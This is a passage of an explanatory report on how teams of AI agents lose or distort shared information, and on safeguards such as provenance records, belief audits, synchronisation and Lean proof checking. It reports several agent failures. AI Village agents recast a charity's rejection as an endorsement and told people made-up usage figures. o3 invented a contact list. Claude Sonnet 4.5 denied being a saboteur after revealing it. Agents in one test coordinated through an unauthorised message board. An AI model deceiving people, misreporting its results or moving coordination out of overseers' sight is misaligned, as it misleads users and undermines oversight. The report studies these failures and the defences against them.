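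Each agent adds to a memory file after 40 actions and summarises the file when it becomes too long. The summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts and reasons behind them. In one project, the agents offered nonprofits a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits. Heifer International replied with a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and added a note to mention it in future messages. They eventually told people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%.

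Here the claim can be checked against the original email, and it had come to mean the opposite. An agent could have discovered this by rereading the email, but the note in memory made that less likely because it presented the endorsement as settled.

False claims also spread directly from agent to agent. AI Digest, which runs the AI Village, describes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* how the model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Every other agent came to believe that the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours. Useful information spread too, as when agents in a gaming contest announced which games they were beating and others copied their choices.

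Sometimes the agents abandoned a true claim even though they had the evidence. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the group chat that it was one, then denied it. Another agent produced the chat log with the time of the message. But some agents couldn't find the message, and the one that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in its own records.

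Agents in the Village write guides and lists of lessons, and can search the Village's history, but they rarely reread what they have written. New agents don't hear about the guides, and older ones relearn the same lessons. Agents do better within a single session, when they often notice that something doesn't match their memory and check the log of their actions.

### Communities that can check their results

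In March 2026, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues launched EinsteinArena, a platform where agents work on mathematical problems. They describe it in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026). Each problem has a public program that can score any proposed solution, a ranking of the best solutions and a discussion board. An agent can download the best solution and continue from it, so it doesn't have to rely on another agent's summary. By May, agents had improved on the best known results for 11 problems.

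One was the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. With spheres of radius 1, two of them overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart. The program adds up the overlaps:

penalty = sum over all pairs of max(0, 2 − distance between centres)

An arrangement is valid if the penalty is zero. The previous record was 593 spheres, so the agents tried to place 594. Several of them spent a while making small improvements to an arrangement with a penalty of about 0.156. Then an agent called alpha_omega_agents found a different kind of arrangement with a penalty of 0.0119.

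KawaiiCorgi, another agent, started from that solution and replaced the scoring formula with one easier to minimise, which brought the penalty extremely close to zero. The agent then noticed that most of the numbers describing the angles between the spheres were very close to whole numbers. Making these values exact produced a valid arrangement.

The community's own work reached 594. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents build on that result, which raised the record to 604. On another problem, about how functions overlap with shifted copies of themselves, five agents improved one another's solutions in turn and raised the best known bound from 0.9610 to 0.9626.

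The scoring program checks whether a solution is correct, but not whether agents describe it accurately on the discussion board. A misleading description does limited harm when others can download the solution and test it themselves. The program itself also needed checking, because ordinary computer arithmetic wasn't precise enough for the kissing number problem. The researchers changed it to calculate with 80 digits.

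Agents can use EinsteinArena without disclosing who operates them, so, as on Moltbook, people may have guided some of the work. This makes it harder to tell how much the agents did alone, but doesn't affect whether the solutions are right. The results may not carry over to subjects where no program can check whether an answer is good.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave their agents much broader tasks. The experiment was partly a response to an incident in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI test coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Unlike the agents on EinsteinArena, these all worked for the same two researchers, and they ran on one computer with ordinary subscriptions costing $800 a month. The researchers gave them a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and instructions to make useful progress and not stop, but no scientific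 ideas.

Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments. Every result had to pass a review by a new agent with no memory of the work. Some results also have proofs that a computer checked step by step.

In one case, the agents reported that they had found certified lower bounds for 269 of 289 standard optimisation problems. In a later audit, another agent discovered that the program checking the certificates had accepted invalid steps. The agents repaired the program, rechecked all the old records and withdrew the original claim. Only 188 of the old certificates passed, and a new run produced valid ones for 203 problems. The agents could make this correction because they had kept the certificates and not just the conclusion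 that 269 had passed.

Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of, and did so before a person had looked at the work. The two researchers have since reviewed part of it and found no major scientific error. The number of papers and pages doesn't show whether the work is right, but the reviews and proofs are evidence that at least some of it is. Checking the rest will take much longer than producing it did. At three working days for each paper or programme, one person would need more than seven months.

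## Which safeguards preserve information without a central agent?

Agents in a peer team or an open community can protect information without giving control to an orchestrator. Some measures take little effort, such as re-grounding, having agents ask for the facts they need so that others don't have to guess, and making one agent responsible for a rule. Others change what the agents share, when they may act or how they check a claim.

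| Safeguard | Loss it mainly addresses | Stage of development | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent record with sources | Claims lose their source or their caveats | Working software, with tests only of simpler versions | Detailed entries take time to write and read |
| Audited belief changes | Weak claims turn into accepted facts | Proposal | Extra work at every update, and true claims may be blocked |
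| Synchronising before shared actions | A fact arrives after the action | Tested on four kinds of task | Agents wait for one another |
| Tests and proof checkers | Agents change or invent facts | In use on very large projects | Someone must state exactly what counts as correct |
| Passing internal states | The sender leaves facts out of its message | Experimental | People can't read what passed between the agents |
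| Training for teamwork | Agents share or use the wrong facts | Experimental | Training, and habits that are hard to inspect |

### Records that keep their sources

Agents with common storage may exchange information even if nobody tells them to. In a November 2026 experiment, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues gave four agents a short arithmetic task and a shared store for notes (*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, 2026). Two of the agents each had half of one computation. The prompts described the store as each agent's own scratch space and never mentioned other agents, but agents still combined the two halves, and did so only through the store. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating any shared storage as a communication channel, with separate areas for different agents and a log of what they write.

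A log shows who wrote an entry, but not what the entry is based on. *Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) describes a fuller record for small scientific communities, released in August with working software. Community members, usually agents, publish Artifacts to a shared history called the CommunityRecord. An Artifact can hold data, an analysis, an imported paper or an argument. Nobody can alter an Artifact after publication, so a correction is a new Artifact that names the old one and explains the replacement.

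An argument must state its claim, the claim's scope, a verdict, the reasoning and the decision it was meant to inform. Each piece of evidence has its own citation, which can point to a single sentence or table cell, and a note on how it bears on the claim. The author must leave out any step that has no evidence or label it an assumption. Members also declare which parts of their Artifacts others may cite as evidence, so a passing remark in a work plan can't later be cited as a finding.

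Pratt's example, which uses invented data, shows how a later agent could review a claim. A table lists a protein in treated cells at below 10% of its normal level. The reviewer follows a citation from the table to the analysis that produced it, then to the raw measurements and the calibration. The raw signal was 190 units in the treated sample and 10,640 in the untreated one, so the protein clearly fell. But the calibration only went down to 25% of the normal amount, and its author had decided to report anything weaker at a nominal 10%. The reviewer can therefore accept the large drop without treating 10% as a measurement. A summary that said "the protein fell to 10%" would have hidden the fact that the figure was nominal.

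In the same example, an argument cites one paper twice, once for its data and once for its own interpretation. The argument's author notes that both citations are to the same study, so an agent that reads the note is less likely to count the paper as two studies that agree.

Entries can cite only earlier entries, so an agent that opens an old entry, such as one giving Friday as the end of the billing freeze, must search for any later entry that replaces it. Pratt's software has a search index for this.

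The software can reject an entry with a missing field, but it can't check whether the reasoning in the field is sound. The record also can't restore an observation that no agent published, although it encourages agents to publish failures and preliminary results that a scientific paper would leave out. Pratt has not yet tested whether agents that use Symposium make fewer mistakes.

There is better evidence for simpler records. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) used three agents to propose experiments and six to run them, with no orchestrator. All nine could read a log of every completed experiment and lists of dead ends, which gave the result and the reason for abandoning each idea. Agents also criticised proposals on a forum before using computing time to test them.

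On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team's models ranked on average at the 74th percentile of public human entries. Autoresearch, a single-agent system with the same language model and the same computing budget for experiments, averaged the 66th. The standard errors were six and seven points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. On a separate task, improving the training of a small language model, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took Autoresearch 65. When both systems then started from a model the team had already improved, the team found seven more improvements, while Autoresearch found none in 100 experiments. These comparisons test the whole design, including the larger number of agents, so they can't show how much the record contributed.

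AutoScientists also stops lucky results from being recorded as facts. Training a model twice can give slightly different scores, so agents repeat any small improvement with a different random seed before they accept it. Suppose a useless change looks like an improvement in 10% of runs. Out of 100 useless changes, about ten would pass a single run, but only about one would pass two independent runs. This check requires an extra run for each apparent success.

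### Auditing changes of belief

A record of published claims may not show why an agent began to act on one of them. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing an agent's beliefs outside the language model, in a graph that links them to evidence. The paper uses "belief" to mean a commitment that guides the agent's later actions, whatever the model itself may think.

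When a new message arrives, the system would suggest a change to the graph. A component called the Cognitive Firewall would then compare the strength of the evidence with signs of manipulation. It could limit or reject a change that has little evidence but relies heavily on signals such as apparent consensus. If five web-shop agents reported that the freeze was over, the graph could show that all five reports came from one reading of the accounts note.

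This October 2026 proposal addresses claims that lose their source and weak claims that gain confidence through repetition. It reports no experimental results and lists false alarms and large systems as likely problems. The firewall would also have to handle hidden profiles, in which a true fact may come from one agent and have no support from the others. *Beyond Text-Passing*, a blueprint for systems with a shared model of the world, similarly suggests recording what each piece of shared information depends on.

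### Waiting before an action that affects others

Agents can read files and search the web at the same time without interfering with one another, but they can't all safely change the same file. Databases handle simultaneous changes with classical techniques such as locks. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says these techniques fit language-model agents poorly. Cursor's trouble with locks is an example.

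*CoAct*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, makes agents coordinate only on actions with lasting effects. Each agent works in its own loop and freely uses tools that change nothing, such as search. It writes short notes to a shared memory when it learns something that could affect a decision. Before any agent alters the shared environment, for example by changing a file, the agents choose the action together.

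In the web shop, the database agent would write "no changes to the billing table before Friday" in the shared memory and carry on. The invoicing agent could prepare its code in the meantime. When it proposed to edit the table, the team could see the note and decide to wait. This protects against accurate information arriving too late, a common problem in the group orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied. It doesn't help if the database agent never writes the note.

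The tests of *CoAct* covered mathematics, web research, financial analysis and helping users with tasks that involve lasting changes. *CoAct* outperformed a single agent, parallel agents that didn't communicate, and agents that talked without a set structure. It also used its communication tokens more efficiently than the agents that talked freely. But adding agents beyond a small team or using a more capable model did not always help.

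A large team may be slower partly because it has to wait for more agents. If each agent has a 90% chance of being ready within a minute, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are ready by then is about 66% for a team of four (0.9⁴) and 35% for a team of ten.

Agents can also check their notes before sharing them. In Mao and Mirhoseini's DeLM system (*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*), agents take subtasks from a queue and write short, verified updates to a context they all read. How much this checking helps depends on whether the agents run a new test or only reread the note.

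### Checks that don't rely on a message

A software test examines the code itself, so its result doesn't depend on whether an agent described the code correctly. The web shop could run a program that rejects every change to the billing table before Friday. The invoicing agent then couldn't break the rule, even if the rule never reached it. But someone would have to turn the accounts note into a check, and update the check if the date moved to Monday.

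Tests cover only the cases they run, whereas a proof checker can cover every case if someone writes out the whole argument in a formal language. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform where many agents can work on one Lean proof. Each entry is a single theorem statement that nobody can edit after publication. Suppose theorem T follows from lemmas A and B. One agent can prove that A and B imply T before anyone has proved either lemma. Other agents can then prove A and B without reading the first agent's work, and the platform marks T as proved once both lemmas are proved.

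Here agents send each other precise statements. The receiver can build on a statement without seeing its proof, which may run to thousands of lines, or anything else.

The largest test of the platform was Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days in August 2026. The computer-checked proof has about 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents wrote about six billion tokens.

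According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), earlier attempts at the project failed because the agents lost track of which results depended on which and repeated one another's work. After Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, the agents used its graph of statements to decide what to prove next and could search descriptions of existing results. The graph served as a shared memory that didn't depend on any agent's summary.

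Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account, says that people gave the team some direction by occasionally commenting on priorities, but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line goal. The agents also kept a shared plan and passed difficult parts to one another.

Before working on a statement, agents usually asked other agents to check whether it was true. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case would work. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. Lean would never have accepted a proof of the false lemma, but the review saved the agents from searching for one.

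Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so a "proved" label on the final theorem did not mean that anyone had checked the whole structure together. When a person asked whether the theorem was finished, an agent answered that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled everything outside the platform, built it as a single project and ran two further checking tools, and the proof passed every check.

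The finished proof preserves correctness better than understanding. In an assessment Anthropic published with the account, Claude noted that the agents had mixed mathematics with bookkeeping in their comments, so the team removed the comments before release. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Working separately simplified the agents' handoffs but made the proof long and hard to read.

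A team of six agents used the platform to turn a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty into 151,000 lines of Lean in 13 days, using about $400 of subscriptions. An earlier, centralised swarm of 30,000 agents produced 130,000 lines from another textbook in seven days, at an estimated cost of $100,000. Chen and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't show that a decentralised team is 250 times cheaper, because the books, models and ways of calculating cost all differed.

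Proof checking also works when people direct the agents. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians at Axiom guided dozens of agents in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The agents began with a blueprint of the proof, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The final formal proof has 43.1 million lines.

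The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom singled out 34 departures from the published record as significant. A missing condition is like the billing rule left out of a handoff. Human readers could miss such gaps, but Lean rejects any step that depends on an unstated condition.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

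A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement says what its author meant. Suppose an agent wants to show that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly writes the condition as "greater than 2 and less than 2". No number meets that condition, so the statement is vacuously true, and Lean will accept a short proof that has nothing to do with primes.

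Such mistakes can be common when models write the statements. Chen and colleagues cite an audit by Bourigault and colleagues (2026) in which only about 43% of the proved statements faithfully expressed the original claim. A list of checked theorems can therefore contain many that are correct but don't answer the question.

On Prove2Me, a person must approve the main goal of a project, the definitions behind it and the most important intermediate results. To help people who can't read Lean, a separate agent sees only the formal code and translates it back into ordinary mathematics. The person compares this translation with the original. In one case, the translation showed that the code also covered the value zero and didn't require two sets of numbers to be related.

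Agents can add other lemmas without human approval. If a lemma is false, no one can prove it, and if it is true but not what was intended, it matters only if it helps to prove the approved goal. In another project, an agent relied on a lemma for part of its proof, and a second agent then disproved the lemma. The first agent added the missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

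With Fermat's Last Theorem, the risk was unusually small because the theorem can be stated in one line. The agents' proof also implies the version of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main public library, so a faulty intermediate definition couldn't have weakened the result. Provenance can help with longer works. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a formal version of a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry. Every formal statement has a permanent link to the original text, so a reader who doubts a statement can compare the two.

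The checker may also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines that Lean wrongly accepted as a proof of the theorem. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such bugs are a good reason to use a second, independently written checker, as Anthropic did.

### Passing internal states instead of text

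A language model converts the text it reads into arrays of numbers and uses them to choose its next words. Programs usually store some of these numbers in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again at every step. An agent could pass this cache to another agent instead of writing a message.

Let H be the sender's history, K the internal state computed from it and M a message written from that state. The data processing inequality gives

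I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; K) ≤ I(Y; H)

The state K may therefore contain facts about the answer Y that the sender would have left out of M. If the accounts note was in the sender's context, the numbers computed from it would reach the invoicing agent without the sender having to decide whether to mention the note.

Passing the complete cache conveys no more information than passing the complete text, because a second copy of the same model could read the text and compute the cache itself. Passing the cache mainly saves time, but the receiver also inherits everything irrelevant in the sender's context. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of an agent that does five unrelated subtasks in a row. By the fifth, its cache still contains material from the other four, which using separate agents would avoid. Agents that run on different models generally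 can't use each other's caches without some form of translation, which can also lose information.

Passing internal states protects against omissions in writing, but makes it harder to trace and review what was passed. People can read a message and notice that it omits a rule, but they can't read a cache this way. A log of the sender's original text would show what the sender had seen, but not which parts influenced the receiver. If the receiver then edited the billing table too early, a developer would have trouble telling whether the rule hadn't reached the receiver or the receiver had ignored it.

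### Training agents to work together

Most systems in use rely on prompts and programs to organise agents whose models were trained mainly to work alone. In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that within a year or two models would learn through training when to start other agents, how to divide a task and how to settle conflicts, because developers can't foresee every situation in a prompt.

Designed structures were still in use in late 2026, despite the prediction. People who had seen less structured agents fail created both Cursor's planners and the graph on Prove2Me. Newer models cooperate better in some of Anthropic's experiments, but that could come from greater general ability rather than training for teamwork.

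Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* that prompt-based cooperation is brittle and that designing a separate reward for each role takes too much manual work. In actor-critic training, a critic estimates how good each choice is, and training makes choices with high estimates more likely. If the reward depends on the team's result, an agent can benefit from sharing a fact that only another agent will use. Training could therefore improve both selection and utilisation, the two skills that agents often lacked in hidden profiles.

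Rewarding agents only for the result does not encourage them to write messages that people can follow. Developers can still read the messages, unlike a cache, but the learned behaviour that produces them is stored in the model's weights. Rewarding messages that identify their sources clearly and keep restrictions intact might help, but it would make the reward harder to design.

Agents can also learn to cooperate without changing their weights. *Great Minds Think Alike* identifies situations in which agents that plan separately are likely to clash, and stores rules for handling them. Each agent later retrieves the relevant rules into its prompt and follows them without exchanging messages. The rules are text, so people can inspect them. A rule can require an invoicing agent to ask before editing a shared table, but it can't supply new information, such as a note from accounts that another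 agent found this morning.

### When no cheap check exists

Some claims are hard to prove but easy to compare with their source. Rereading one email could have shown the agents in the AI Village that a charity had turned them down. There is no source to check for questions such as whether a game is fun, a literature review is fair, or a company should change its strategy. A formal checker can't help with these until someone has defined success, and the definition may leave out what matters most.

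The team must then decide how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a claim is wrong with probability p, a check would catch the error with probability d, and acting on the error would cost an agent L hours. For one agent, a check that takes c hours saves time on average if

p × d × L > c

With p = 10%, d = 80% and L = 10, a two-hour check saves a single agent an expected 0.8 hours, so it isn't worthwhile. If five agents rely on the claim, the same check saves the team an expected four hours. Each agent might sensibly skip the check even though the team would benefit if one of them did it. Assigning the check to one agent solves this problem, and recording the result saves the others from repeating the work.

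The right amount of checking also depends on what the team will do with the answer, so Symposium requires each argument to include its purpose. An uncertain finding may be good enough for choosing an inexpensive next experiment but not for recommending a treatment to patients. If the stakes are high, the team may have to repeat the experiment or ask the people concerned, which can take as long as the original work.
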